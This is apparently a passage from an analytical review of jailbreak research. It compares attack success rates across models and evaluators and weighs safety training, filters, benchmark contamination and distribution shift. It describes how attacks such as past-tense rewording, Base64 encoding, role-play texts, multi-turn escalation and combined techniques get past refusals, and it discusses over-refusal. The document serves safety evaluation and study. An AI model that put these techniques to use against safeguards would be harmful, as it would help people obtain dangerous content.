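Xu and colleagues provide the widest comparison. They ran 13 published attacks on 10 models from 2023 to 2025, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. GPT-4o and a second automated judge scored the replies, and people settled the disagreements. Newer models have since replaced all 10, so the results are history, but they let us compare age with other explanations. The table gives the average success rate over all 13 attacks and the rates for three of them, in percent:

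| Model | Year | All 13 attacks | GPTFuzzer (2023) | ReNeLLM (2023) | ActorBreaker (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 59.2 | 92.5 | 83.0 | 70.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 2023 | 61.9 | 85.0 | 91.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | 56.6 | 87.5 | 82.0 | 79.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2024 | 41.6 | 23.0 | 66.0 | 68.0 |
| o1-mini | 2024 | 16.8 | 9.0 | 68.5 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 2024 | 61.6 | 88.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
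| Qwen2.5-Max | 2025 | 35.1 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 23.6 | 64.0 | 27.0 | 25.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 23.2 | 1.0 | 79.5 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 61.8 | 56.0 | 81.0 | 64.5 |

Xu and colleagues describe a "qualitative leap" in resistance between earlier and more recent models. On average, about 61 percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded on the 2023 models, 44 percent on those from 2024 and 36 percent on those from 2025. But attempts succeeded slightly more often on DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen3-235B than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and least often on o1-mini, which came out the same year as DeepSeek-v3. In a linear fit, release year accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation among the 10 models' averages (R² of about 0.26), and with so few models, chance alone could well produce a relationship that strong.

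Comparing models from one company supports the same conclusion. Alibaba made all three Qwen models, and the newest was the worst at resisting jailbreaks. Size didn't help much either, since Llama-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, resisted them better than Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion.

The paper's text gives both o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet an average of approximately 17 percent, but its table gives Claude 23.2 percent, which matches the average of the individual results listed there. At 23.2 percent, Claude is still among the three most resistant models, but it is practically level with Gemini rather than o1-mini.

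An average also hides how uneven a model's defenses can be. GPTFuzzer and ReNeLLM are both attacks from 2023. GPTFuzzer makes many variants of complete jailbreak texts, while ReNeLLM rewords a harmful request and embeds it in a task that looks harmless, such as completing code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet blocked almost every GPTFuzzer attempt, but ReNeLLM succeeded against it nearly four times out of five. Gemini 2.0 Flash was more vulnerable to GPTFuzzer than to ReNeLLM. Qwen2.5-Max stopped every ReNeLLM attempt but failed 73 percent of the time against ActorBreaker, which leads the model toward a harmful answer over several turns.

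The models rank in different orders under different attacks. If the overall amount of safety training alone determined how well they resist jailbreaks, the order would stay roughly the same. Claude's safety training looks excellent against GPTFuzzer but poor against ReNeLLM, though both attacks date from 2023. This pattern fits narrow coverage better than a general shortage of safety training.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because ReNeLLM was the least consistent of the 13 attacks when Xu and colleagues repeated them on the same requests. On a separate set of requests, GPTFuzzer succeeded against Claude 18 percent of the time and ReNeLLM 36 percent. ReNeLLM was still the stronger attack, but by 18 percentage points instead of 78.5.

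### Had the models seen the questions?

HarmBench has been public since early 2024, so a developer could have trained a later model, deliberately or by accident, to refuse the specific requests in it. That model would look safer on HarmBench than it is elsewhere. Xu and colleagues checked for this in two ways.

They wrote a separate set of requests that overlapped as little as possible with HarmBench. Nearly all the success rates on this set are multiples of 2 percent, which suggests it contains about 50 requests. They report that the advantage of newer models fell only slightly, from 40.2 points on HarmBench to 36.0 on the new set, and conclude that exposure to the benchmark can't explain the improvement.

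Those two figures match a comparison of just four models, with two weak older ones (Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) against the two strongest newer ones (o1-mini and Claude). The paper's new-set results for all the models except Gemini are less encouraging. The four older models average 48.4 percent and the five newer ones 42.5 percent, a difference of about 6 points, compared with about 15 points on HarmBench. As a group, the newer models lose more than half of their advantage when the requests are unfamiliar.

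The differences between developers change much less on the new requests. Claude averages about 22 percent and o1-mini 26, while DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen3-235B remain near 61. Prior exposure to the questions therefore cannot explain why some companies' models did so much better than others.

An attack called LLM-Adaptive never succeeded against Qwen2.5-Max on HarmBench but succeeded 74 percent of the time on the new requests. ReNeLLM's success rate against the same model rose from 0 to 66 percent. Alibaba may have trained the model, or adjusted a filter, on requests like those in HarmBench, or the data could contain a mistake. Large changes also occur in the other direction, with GPTFuzzer falling from 88.5 to 12 percent against DeepSeek-v3, so any single result in these tables is weak evidence.

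For the other check, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on HarmBench to see whether this could make them as resistant as the best newer models. The average jailbreak success rate fell by 27.9 points on HarmBench and by 26.1 on the new requests. The resulting rate on HarmBench, 32.1 percent, was still well above the 19.8 percent for o1-mini and Claude. However, the retrained Mistral's results on HarmBench are identical, in all 13 rows, to the retrained Qwen's results on the new requests. One of the two columns is probably a copying error, and both averages depend on these columns.

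If the figures are roughly right, models trained on the benchmark also became harder to jailbreak with requests they had not been trained on. Such contamination would distort the benchmark score, but it would also provide some useful safety training.

### When filters look like training

A more serious problem is that most of these comparisons test whole services, which can include safeguards outside the model. In Anthropic's own test, its Constitutional Classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate by more than 80 percentage points without changing the model. The best and worst models in Xu's table are only 45 points apart. In a comparison like this, the version with classifiers would appear to have had far better safety training.

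Filters could also produce the difference Davies found between biology and other harms. UK AISI says that a developer may design a monitoring model to counter only one category of misuse. If such a model screened biology requests, experts would need hours to get past it, while requests about other harms would face only the main model's own refusals. The gap between five hours and 10 minutes therefore doesn't show whether the safety training was equally thorough for both or much more thorough for biology.

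In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, models available only through their developers' services tend to resist attacks better than open-weight models. Four of the five service-only models have the four lowest average attack success rates. The exception is GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the five. The open-weight models range from 41.6 to 61.9 percent. Xu and colleagues list "guardrails" among the safety methods for o1-mini, Claude and Gemini, the three most resistant models. In a separate test of added defenses, they also found that a filter that reads a model's internal states could stop most attacks almost completely. They nonetheless attribute the gains of newer models mainly to better alignment, though their comparison can't separate its effect from that of filtering.

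Account controls can have a similar effect. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, a commentary from the China Media Project, reports that Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max gave detailed recipes for drugs and explosives in response to a simple tactic that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier, a loophole OpenAI had long since closed. When the testers tried one of the prompts on ChatGPT, OpenAI terminated their accounts. An attacker who loses the account after one prompt has little chance to revise the attack, regardless of the model's safety training.

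Evaluators could run jailbreak tests with system-level safeguards on and off, which would show how much protection comes from the model itself. In its July 2026 tests, CAISI switched these safeguards off to measure what OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 could do, and kept them on to measure how well they resisted misuse (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026).

### Models without filters

Evaluators can avoid this problem with open-weight models by running their own copies without the developer's filters. CAISI could not have done this for every model in its 2025 comparison, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* is wrong to report that it did. At least some of the American models may therefore have had filters when the DeepSeek models had none.

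One American model, however, was gpt-oss, which OpenAI does release for download. If it was among the reference models in the jailbreak test, and if 8 percent is a simple average of all four, gpt-oss responded to at most 32 percent of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. R1-0528 responded to 94 percent. The most likely explanation for such a large gap between two models without outside filters would be how their developers trained them.

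The July 2026 tests give more direct evidence. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on CAISI's own servers. CAISI sent the model 30 plainly malicious requests about computer attacks, first directly and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. GLM-5.2 fully complied with few requests in either case, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI describes the model as moderately robust to public jailbreaks in both cybersecurity and biology.

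So an open-weight model with no outside filter can hold up fairly well against publicly available attacks. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a useful comparison because it came out only about two months earlier and is nearly equal in ability. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on GPQA and V4 Pro scored 90.4. On CAISI's private software test, they scored 41.7 and 43.8. Since age, ability and outside filters are roughly equal, the developers' training is the most plausible source of any difference in robustness. But CAISI's finding is tentative, and with 30 requests, each one changes the result by more than 3 points.

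The research group Neo Research tried an even older attack on Chinese models, the "Do Anything Now" role-play, which was then three years old. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that it worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but failed on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Some new models, including Chinese ones, can therefore resist old attacks. This result doesn't isolate the effect of training as well as CAISI's does, because a filter could have blocked the attack on either of the models where it failed.

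GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused in 10 tasks that required it to develop working attacks on software. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with offensive work when the request lacks openly malicious wording. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese ones. In joint British and American tests, reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks. An attacker who can get help just by asking doesn't need a jailbreak, so results like these show which requests the safeguards cover, not how well they resist disguised requests.

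### What the developers did differently

Even where filters can be ruled out, "training" is a very broad explanation. Xu and colleagues list a safety method for each of their 10 models, but the entries for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-235B are "not disclosed". Most of the others name standard techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback for Claude and Gemini. None includes how many harmful requests or jailbreaks the developer trained on, so the list can't show whether the models that resisted best had more safety training, broader training or a different kind.

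The most suggestive entry is deliberative alignment, which Xu and colleagues list for o1-mini, the model with the lowest average. They hypothesize that teaching the model to reason about its refusals helped, along with extensive testing by outsiders and several layers of defense. The comparison can't test this hypothesis, because o1-mini also had guardrails and no other model on the list was trained with deliberative alignment.

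Differences in what developers train their models to refuse can also distort this comparison. Xu and colleagues judged every model on the same 200 requests and did not report how often each one complied when asked directly, so a request that a model would have answered anyway can count as a success for all 13 attacks. UK AISI reduces this problem by seeking answers that break the company's own policy, although companies with different policies then face somewhat different tests. CAISI reports results with and without a jailbreak, which shows how much the jailbreak added. The jailbreak added very little for GLM-5.2 on malicious cybersecurity questions.

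### Who did the measuring

Some of the evaluators have a stake in the results. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and it tested DeepSeek because President Trump's AI Action Plan required it to evaluate Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the findings by declaring that "American AI dominates". CAISI is also the American industry's main contact in the government. These ties are a reason to ask how CAISI chose the jailbreaking technique and the reference models, but they don't make the 94 percent figure wrong, and independent tests by Cisco and FAR.AI also found DeepSeek models easy to jailbreak. CAISI later reported that public jailbreaks had little effect on GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, which is some evidence that it wasn't only trying to embarrass Chinese companies.

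Companies also test their rivals' models. In September 2026, Anthropic found that relatively simple techniques could bypass the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Z.ai had delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety testing. Anthropic's finding may be correct, though it concerns a competitor's model, which can be downloaded. It doesn't contradict CAISI's finding, since the two tested different versions and Anthropic may have used jailbreaks that weren't public.

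UK AISI has a different interest, because its testers help companies find and repair weaknesses. When Davies credits investment for the progress, he is partly crediting work like his own. UK AISI also doesn't name the models or companies in its published comparisons, so outsiders can't match the seven-hour model to a developer's account of its training. Nor can they find out whether the experts spent those hours getting past the model's refusals or past a classifier.

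## Experiments that change the safety training itself

Comparing models from different companies can suggest that safety training makes a difference, but can't prove it. Even two models as similar as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro differ in pretraining data, instruction tuning and what their developers wanted them to refuse. Any of these differences could explain why one resists jailbreaks better than the other.

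Researchers can isolate the effect of safety training by making two copies of one model, so that age, size and pretraining are identical, then giving one copy extra safety training and running the same attacks on both. Ideally the other copy gets just as much extra training on harmless material, because any further training can change how readily a model refuses. If attacks become less successful only against the copy trained on safety examples, those examples caused the improvement.

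After training a model against an attack, researchers can also choose whether to test it with the same attack on new harmful requests, a slightly altered version, or an unrelated attack. The results differ a great deal between these tests, which matters for the argument from old attacks. If training stops only the attacks it includes, a developer can do a lot of training and still leave many old attacks working.

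Outside researchers mostly run these experiments on small open models or through a company's fine-tuning service, and they add safety examples after the developer has finished training the model. The results might be different if a developer included the same examples in its own training.

### Direct requests

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues measured how many safety examples a model needs before it stops answering plainly harmful requests. They trained copies of LLaMA 7B, a small pretrained model from Meta, on the same 20,000 general instructions. They added 100 to 2,000 harmful instructions with safe answers, mostly refusals, to the training data for every copy but one.

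Without safety examples in the training data, 44 of the first 50 replies to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding as few as 100 safety examples made replies less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000, or about 2 to 5 percent of the training data, made them much less harmful. Results were very similar for a larger LLaMA model and for Falcon 7B, which belongs to another model family.

The experiment shows that a model needs few examples to learn to refuse direct requests. It doesn't show how many the model needs to resist jailbreaks, because Bianchi and colleagues did not test any, though they expected experts to find some. They also rated how harmful the replies were instead of counting successful attempts, so they give no attack success rates for before and after adding the examples.

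One of their findings does hint at trouble with disguised requests. The researchers had rewritten the harmful requests from questions into instructions. When they trained the model on the original questions instead, it complied with harmful instructions more often, although only the grammatical form of the training requests had changed.

### The cost in harmless requests

Extra safety training hardly affected LLaMA's general ability. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the copy trained without safety examples scored 79.65 and the copy trained on 2,000 of them scored 79.33. But the copy trained on 2,000 gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 XSTest prompts, which were harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

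Tests like PIQA contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they can miss over-refusal almost entirely. Steady scores on them after safety training don't show that the model still answers harmless questions about weedkiller.

Bianchi and colleagues say their results for general ability agree with Meta's Llama 2 paper, also from 2023, which found that adding safety data did little damage to helpfulness if there was enough helpfulness data. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the over-refusals come from a shortage of examples like those in XSTest. If they are right, a developer could reduce the problem by adding harmless requests that look harmful, without removing any refusals from the training data.

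Researchers usually measure over-refusal as a rate:

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests tested.

The over-refusal rate depends heavily on which harmless requests the tester picks. XSTest uses prompts that an overcautious model is likely to refuse. Other researchers use borderline requests on the same subjects as the harmful ones, or ordinary messages that people have sent to chatbots. A model could refuse a fifth of the borderline requests and almost none of the ordinary ones, so over-refusal rates from different studies are no easier to compare than attack success rates.

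### Requests in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that putting harmful requests in the past tense could also get leading commercial models to answer them. They had a language model rephrase 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They made up to 20 attempts per request and counted it as a success if any attempt produced an unsafe answer. GPT-4o answered 1 percent of the direct requests and 88 percent of those in the past tense. With only one attempt per request, the past-tense version worked 57 percent of the time.

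Requests in the future tense worked less well, succeeding 61 percent of the time on GPT-4o and 5 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the past tense succeeded 53 percent of the time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the models' training data may have contained more harmful requests about the future, or that models treat questions about history as less harmful.

They then tried to repair the weakness in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train it on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with the same one-line refusal, and kept the other 50 requests for testing. They also mixed in ordinary conversations to stop the model from refusing everything.

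Every version of the repair used the same 394 refusals, and only the number of ordinary conversations changed. The conversation counts in the table are approximate, calculated from the proportions in the paper. The success rates come from the GPT-4 judge, and the over-refusal rates come from 100 borderline requests.

| Refusals as a share of the added data | Ordinary conversations | Success with the past tense | Over-refusal |
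|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | None | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to stop the attack almost completely. The model had not seen the test requests in training, so it had learned to recognize the trick in requests about new harmful subjects.

The 74 percent success rate was measured on all 100 requests and the others on only the 50 test requests, but that could hardly explain such a large drop. Differences among the repaired versions are less certain, because a single request changes the rate by 2 percentage points. The rates also depend on the judge, with the three judges giving 10, 24 and 38 percent for the mildest repair.

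Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that this mildest version compares well with Llama-3 8B, which had an attack success rate of 27 percent and an over-refusal rate of 19 percent. The attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 74 percent to 24, while the model refused only three more borderline requests in 100. When refusals made up 5 percent of the training data, the attack stopped working, but the model declined more than a fifth of the borderline requests.

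The table also shows that the number of safety examples is a poor measure of safety training. All four repaired models learned from the same 394 refusals, yet one declined 6 percent of the borderline requests and another declined 61 percent. The balance between refusals and ordinary conversations probably explains much of the difference, though the models with more conversations also had more training overall.

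The over-refusal rates may understate how often the model now refuses harmless requests. The borderline requests matched the harmful ones in subject but not in tense. Genuine questions about the history of crime or warfare resemble the new training examples more closely, so the model may have become especially reluctant to answer them.

The experiment tested the repaired models only on direct and past-tense requests, so it doesn't show whether they also became safer against future-tense requests or less similar attacks such as ciphers and role-play.

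Later in 2024, the researchers tested requests reworded in the past tense on OpenAI's new o1 reasoning models. The attack succeeded on 84 percent of requests with o1-mini and 78 percent with o1-preview. Many of the answers were general or left out details, so they were less useful to an attacker than the success rates suggest. O1-mini had the best average resistance to Xu and colleagues' 13 attacks but was still vulnerable to a change of tense, although the two studies used different judges and numbers of attempts.

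### Variety without more data

In their rapid response experiments, Peng and colleagues also tested the effects of the variety and the number of training examples separately. They trained a classifier to screen requests to GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and left the models themselves unchanged.

The researchers filled two training sets of the same size, one by repeating the single example of each attack strategy and the other with a language model's imitations of those examples. Familiar and altered attacks together still succeeded about 12 percent of the time after training on the repeated examples, compared with about 1.3 percent after training on the imitations.

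The sets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the ninefold difference. This is strong evidence that training a defense on many examples of one jailbreak can do little to protect against related ones. A critic could therefore be right that a developer's training data was too narrow, even if an old attack appeared in it thousands of times.

Using a more capable model to write the imitations helped less, and not consistently. The success rate was about 40 percent lower with the strongest model than with the weakest, but some increases in capability between the two left the rate unchanged or raised it slightly.

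The kind of defense affected how much protection carried over to altered attacks. Peng and colleagues also tested a filter that searched for text patterns written by a language model. The filter worked very well against the familiar attacks but lost more of its effect when the attacks changed. A list of known phrases gives extremely narrow coverage, since an attacker only needs to avoid those phrases.

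Peng and colleagues measured over-refusal on WildChat, a collection of messages that people had sent to ChatGPT, after removing offensive material. The classifier had also been trained on WildChat messages, which they acknowledge probably helped its score. The test provides little evidence about borderline requests, where a stricter classifier is most likely to make mistakes.

All the variants came from the same six strategies as the training examples. Peng and colleagues did not test whether training on five of the strategies would also stop the sixth.

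### Attacks outside the training

Training a model against one attack may give it little protection from an unrelated one, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion's test of R2D2, an open model, shows. R2D2's developers had trained it against GCG, which searches for character strings that make refusal less likely. Putting harmful requests in the past tense raised the attack success rate on R2D2 from 23 to 98 percent, the highest of the eight models in the main comparison. Under a stricter judge, Llama-3 70B, the rate rose from 21 to 56 percent.

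The researchers did not test the same model without its GCG training, so they can't say whether that training helped at all against past-tense prompts, though it clearly didn't help enough. An unusual string of characters has little in common with a normal question about history, except that both may accompany the same harmful request.

GPT-4o shows a similar pattern. GCG strings developed on another model worked for 47 percent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1 percent of requests to GPT-4o. According to the same judge, past-tense requests succeeded 47 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65 percent on GPT-4o. However, these are two different models, and outsiders don't know how much of the improvement against GCG came from training.

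Xu and colleagues provide a broader test with CircuitBreaker, a defense from 2024. It retrains a model to disrupt the internal activity that produces harmful answers, so it doesn't depend on recognizing one kind of prompt. In principle, this should help against attacks that disguise requests in very different ways. They applied it to Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and measured the share of previously successful attacks that it stopped:

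share stopped = (success rate before − success rate after) ÷ success rate before.

The table gives the results for eight of the 13 attacks, in percent:

| Attack | What it does | Stopped on Mistral-7B | Stopped on Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BON | Makes many small changes to the text | 94 | 91 |
| LLM-Adaptive | Searches for wording that makes the model start by agreeing | 90 | 90 |
| GPTFuzzer | Makes variants of complete jailbreak texts | 97 | 87 |
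| ReNeLLM | Puts the request inside a task that looks harmless | 69 | 61 |
| PAIR | Has another model revise the prompt after refusals | 47 | 76 |
| DrAttack | Splits the request into parts | 23 | 97 |
| CodeAttacker | Expresses the request as code | 80 | 29 |
| ActorBreaker | Approaches the subject over several turns | 63 | 24 |

The retraining helped against every attack, which is good evidence that safety training can do more than block one known text. But it helped much more against some attacks than others. If these tests started from the success rates in the undefended comparison, LLM-Adaptive's success rate on Llama fell from 97 to about 10 percent, while ActorBreaker's fell only from 68 to about 51 percent.

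The weaknesses also differed between the models. The retraining stopped nearly all DrAttack successes on Llama but fewer than a quarter on Mistral. Against CodeAttacker, it was much more effective on Mistral than on Llama. The same method can evidently leave different gaps in different models, so developers can't assume that a fix will work as well on their next model as it did on the last.

A filter that reads the model's internal states also did poorly against ActorBreaker. It stopped only 32 percent of the attack's successes on Mistral and 46 percent on Llama, compared with at least 96 percent for each of 11 other attacks on both models. The filter was also weak against Multijail, which translates requests into other languages. CircuitBreaker did better than the filter against Multijail on both models, and against ActorBreaker on Mistral. Xu and colleagues suggest combining safety training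 with filters, and these results support that, because each can stop some attacks that the other misses.

On Llama, the most effective defense against ActorBreaker was a safety reminder in the system prompt, which stopped 62 percent of the attacks that otherwise succeeded, compared with only 15 percent on Mistral. Xu and colleagues think such reminders depend on the safety training a model already has. If so, Llama's safety training was enough for it to refuse many of these requests, but the model didn't apply that training without the reminder.

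CircuitBreaker slightly reduced accuracy on mathematics and logic tasks and needed no extra text during use. Xu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal when evaluating defenses. The LLaMA experiments showed that a model can keep its benchmark scores while refusing many harmless requests, so it remains unclear how much CircuitBreaker reduces a model's usefulness overall.

### More safety training for DeepSeek-R1

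Huawei and Zhejiang University have given R1 more safety training, the remedy that *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* implies. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek had rated the original model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

According to Zhejiang University and Huawei's public description of the project, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* ("DeepSeek-R1-Safe Framework"), the developers built a collection of safety examples in Chinese and English, including safe answers and reasoning about why a request is harmful. They used these examples for supervised training and then applied reinforcement learning. The description doesn't give the number of examples, the attack success rate or the over-refusal rate.

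When Huawei announced the model in September 2025, it said the model defended against nearly 100 percent of common harmful requests, Reuters reported in *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring*. The figure fell to 40 percent when testers disguised the requests with role-play, invented scenarios or encoding.

If these figures are right, more safety training nearly eliminated harmful answers to direct requests but left the model easy to jailbreak. The training may still have helped against jailbreaks, but we can't tell because the press reports don't include the original R1's results on the same disguised requests. DeepSeek's own jailbreak results for R1 can't be used for comparison, because the two companies used different requests and judges.

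Huawei also reported an overall defense rate of 83 percent, which it said was 8 to 15 percent better than models including the original R1. If the overall rate is a simple average of direct and disguised requests, the direct ones must have made up about 70 percent of the test:

0.72 × 100 + 0.28 × 40 ≈ 83.

The same model would have scored lower overall on a test with more jailbreaks. With equal numbers, its overall score would have been about 70 percent.

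Huawei also defines safety more broadly than most jailbreak researchers do. Chinese regulators require public AI services to reflect "socialist values", and Huawei counts avoiding politically sensitive topics as a successful defense. Some of those successes would count as over-refusals in another country's test. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules*, reports that the model stayed within 1 percent of R1 on tests of knowledge, mathematical reasoning and writing about counterfactual situations. None of those tests measures how often the model refuses harmless requests.

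All these results are Huawei's claims about its own model. A search for outside tests could turn up a different model, because *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) describes another retrained version of R1 that is also called DeepSeek-R1-Safe.

For reasoning models, the content of the safety examples can matter as much as having them. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* reports that training on safe answers taken directly from R1 did not significantly improve safety. The researchers traced this to five risky patterns and got much better results when they addressed those patterns while preparing the data. Short or template-based reasoning made the models about as safe as long reasoning did. A developer who got poor results from R1's safe answers would therefore have needed better examples, since more of the same might have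 changed very little.

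## Distribution shift: requests unlike those in safety training

Huawei's retrained R1 reportedly blocked nearly all plainly worded harmful requests but only 40 percent of disguised ones. We would expect such a gap if a model learns to refuse harmful requests only in the forms it saw during safety training. Researchers call a difference between training inputs and later inputs a distribution shift. Whether distribution shift is an alternative explanation to weak safety training, as people sometimes suggest, depends on why the training inputs were so limited.

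### Understanding a request without refusing it

Base64 is a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A sentence in Base64 looks like gibberish, but large models see enough Base64 during pretraining to learn to read it. Instruction tuning then teaches them, mostly through examples in ordinary language, to treat messages as tasks, and they do the same with other inputs they can read, including Base64.

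Safety training teaches a model to refuse, using a much smaller collection of requests, most of them probably in plain prose. These requests share a harmful purpose, but they also share a form, such as direct questions with alarming words in them. Because purpose and form nearly always occur together in the data, a model can earn the same reward by responding to either one. If its refusals depend on the form, it treats a request with the same purpose in a different form as a task and answers it.

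Two sets make the idea exact. Let *A* be the harmful inputs the model can act on, meaning that it understands them and could answer usefully. Let *R* be the harmful inputs on which its refusals hold. The dangerous inputs are those in *A* but not in *R*:

gap = *A* \ *R*.

A Base64 request that a model can't read lies outside *A*, so it does no harm until a more capable model can read it.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why jailbreaks succeed. In mismatched generalization, an input is unlike the safety training data, and the model's abilities extend to it but its refusals do not. In competing objectives, an instruction brings the model's training to be helpful into conflict with its training to refuse. A jailbreak's success does not show which reason applies, but mismatched generalization is a claim about the training data, so finding many similar attacks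 in that data would refute it.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) further distinguishes "mismatched generalization", where the safety data omits material that was in the pretraining data, from a lack of robustness, where the safety data has some examples but too few. More of the same examples could fix the lack of robustness, but they would do little for a language or format that the safety data omits.

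### The *Jailbroken* experiments

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 in the spring of 2023. They took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, so the subjects were ones the developers already knew about. They sent each request plainly and in up to 29 other ways, and labeled the replies by hand. Some attacks changed the form of the request, others relied on competing objectives, and the strongest did both. The table gives the share of requests that drew harmful answers, in percent:

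| Kind of attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3 | 0 |
| Only the question in Base64 | 9 | 0 |
| Only the answer in Base64 | 6 | 3 |
| Question and answer both in Base64 | 34 | 38 |
| Request hidden among unrelated tasks | 44 | 47 |
| AIM, a popular role-play text | 75 | 0 |
| Broadest combination of techniques | 94 | 81 |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100 | 100 |

Wei and colleagues call the last row an adaptive attack, but it only counts whether any of a set of fixed attacks succeeded.

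*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* uses Base64 as its main example of mismatched generalization, but GPT-4 still refused 88 percent of requests and Claude 97 percent when only the question was encoded. Refusals failed much more often when the models also had to answer in Base64. The models had probably never been trained to write refusals in Base64, so the shift may affect a model's answer as much as its reading of the request.

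The combined attacks mix distribution shift with competing objectives, so a 94 percent success rate doesn't measure the effect of shift alone. Attacks that only obscured the wording usually succeeded less than 40 percent of the time, although one that split up sensitive words reached 59 percent on Claude.

Wei and colleagues tested their three best attacks on another 317 requests to check that they hadn't fitted the attacks to the first 32. GPT-4 had written the new requests, and neither GPT-4 nor Claude answered any of them when asked plainly. The researchers did not look at the new requests until they had collected the results. The broadest combination of attacks succeeded on 93 percent of the requests with GPT-4 and 87 percent with Claude. AIM succeeded on 86 percent with GPT-4 and none with Claude.

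Claude's resistance to role-play is the most useful result for judging safety training. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and they write that every attack of this kind failed. Their table shows one role-play prompt succeeding on three of the 32 requests (9 percent), still far below its 50 percent on GPT-4. Yet for every request, at least one attack succeeded against Claude. The training apparently worked very well against role-play but did not protect Claude from other attacks.

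Claude also refused a harmless question inside the same role-plays. It seems to have learned to refuse the role-play itself, whatever the user was asking for. If so, even where safety training succeeded, it taught the model to respond to the form of a request. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their explanations only indirectly, because they had no access to the models' training data.

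Developers have since closed much of this gap. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports that static obfuscation is "near-fully neutralised" on three Anthropic models from 2026 (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1). The attacks that still work are mostly adaptive. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this improvement comes from safety training and how much from Anthropic's classifiers.

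We also don't know how often models refuse harmless requests that have been encoded or otherwise transformed. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reviews 11 papers on attacks that transform a request, along with two standard tests of over-refusal. The attack papers measure what happens to harmful content, while the over-refusal tests use harmless requests in ordinary wording, so a model that refused every encoded message would look perfectly safe. Wei and colleagues did put one harmless question through their attacks, but one question is too few to give a rate.

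### Known attacks in combination

If safety training teaches a model to recognize particular forms of request, attacks it resists individually might still succeed in combination. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*. They combined three elements: a comparison of acceptable and unacceptable answers, an expert role for the model, and a demand that it rate its own answer. They used 10 harmful requests in each of seven categories, such as malware and fraud. The comparison alone succeeded 14.3 percent of the time, and all three elements together 71.4 percent.

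Those percentages are less precise than they look. Every rate in the comparison is a multiple of one seventh, so the researchers seem to have counted categories instead of requests. The attack went from working in one of seven categories to five. With so few categories, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 10.

The results also don't show that the model could resist each element separately, because Shida and colleagues report a result for the comparison alone but not for the self-rating or the expert role alone. The comparison and the self-rating together succeeded in five categories, and adding the expert role didn't raise that number. The demand for a self-rating might account for most of the attack's success by itself.

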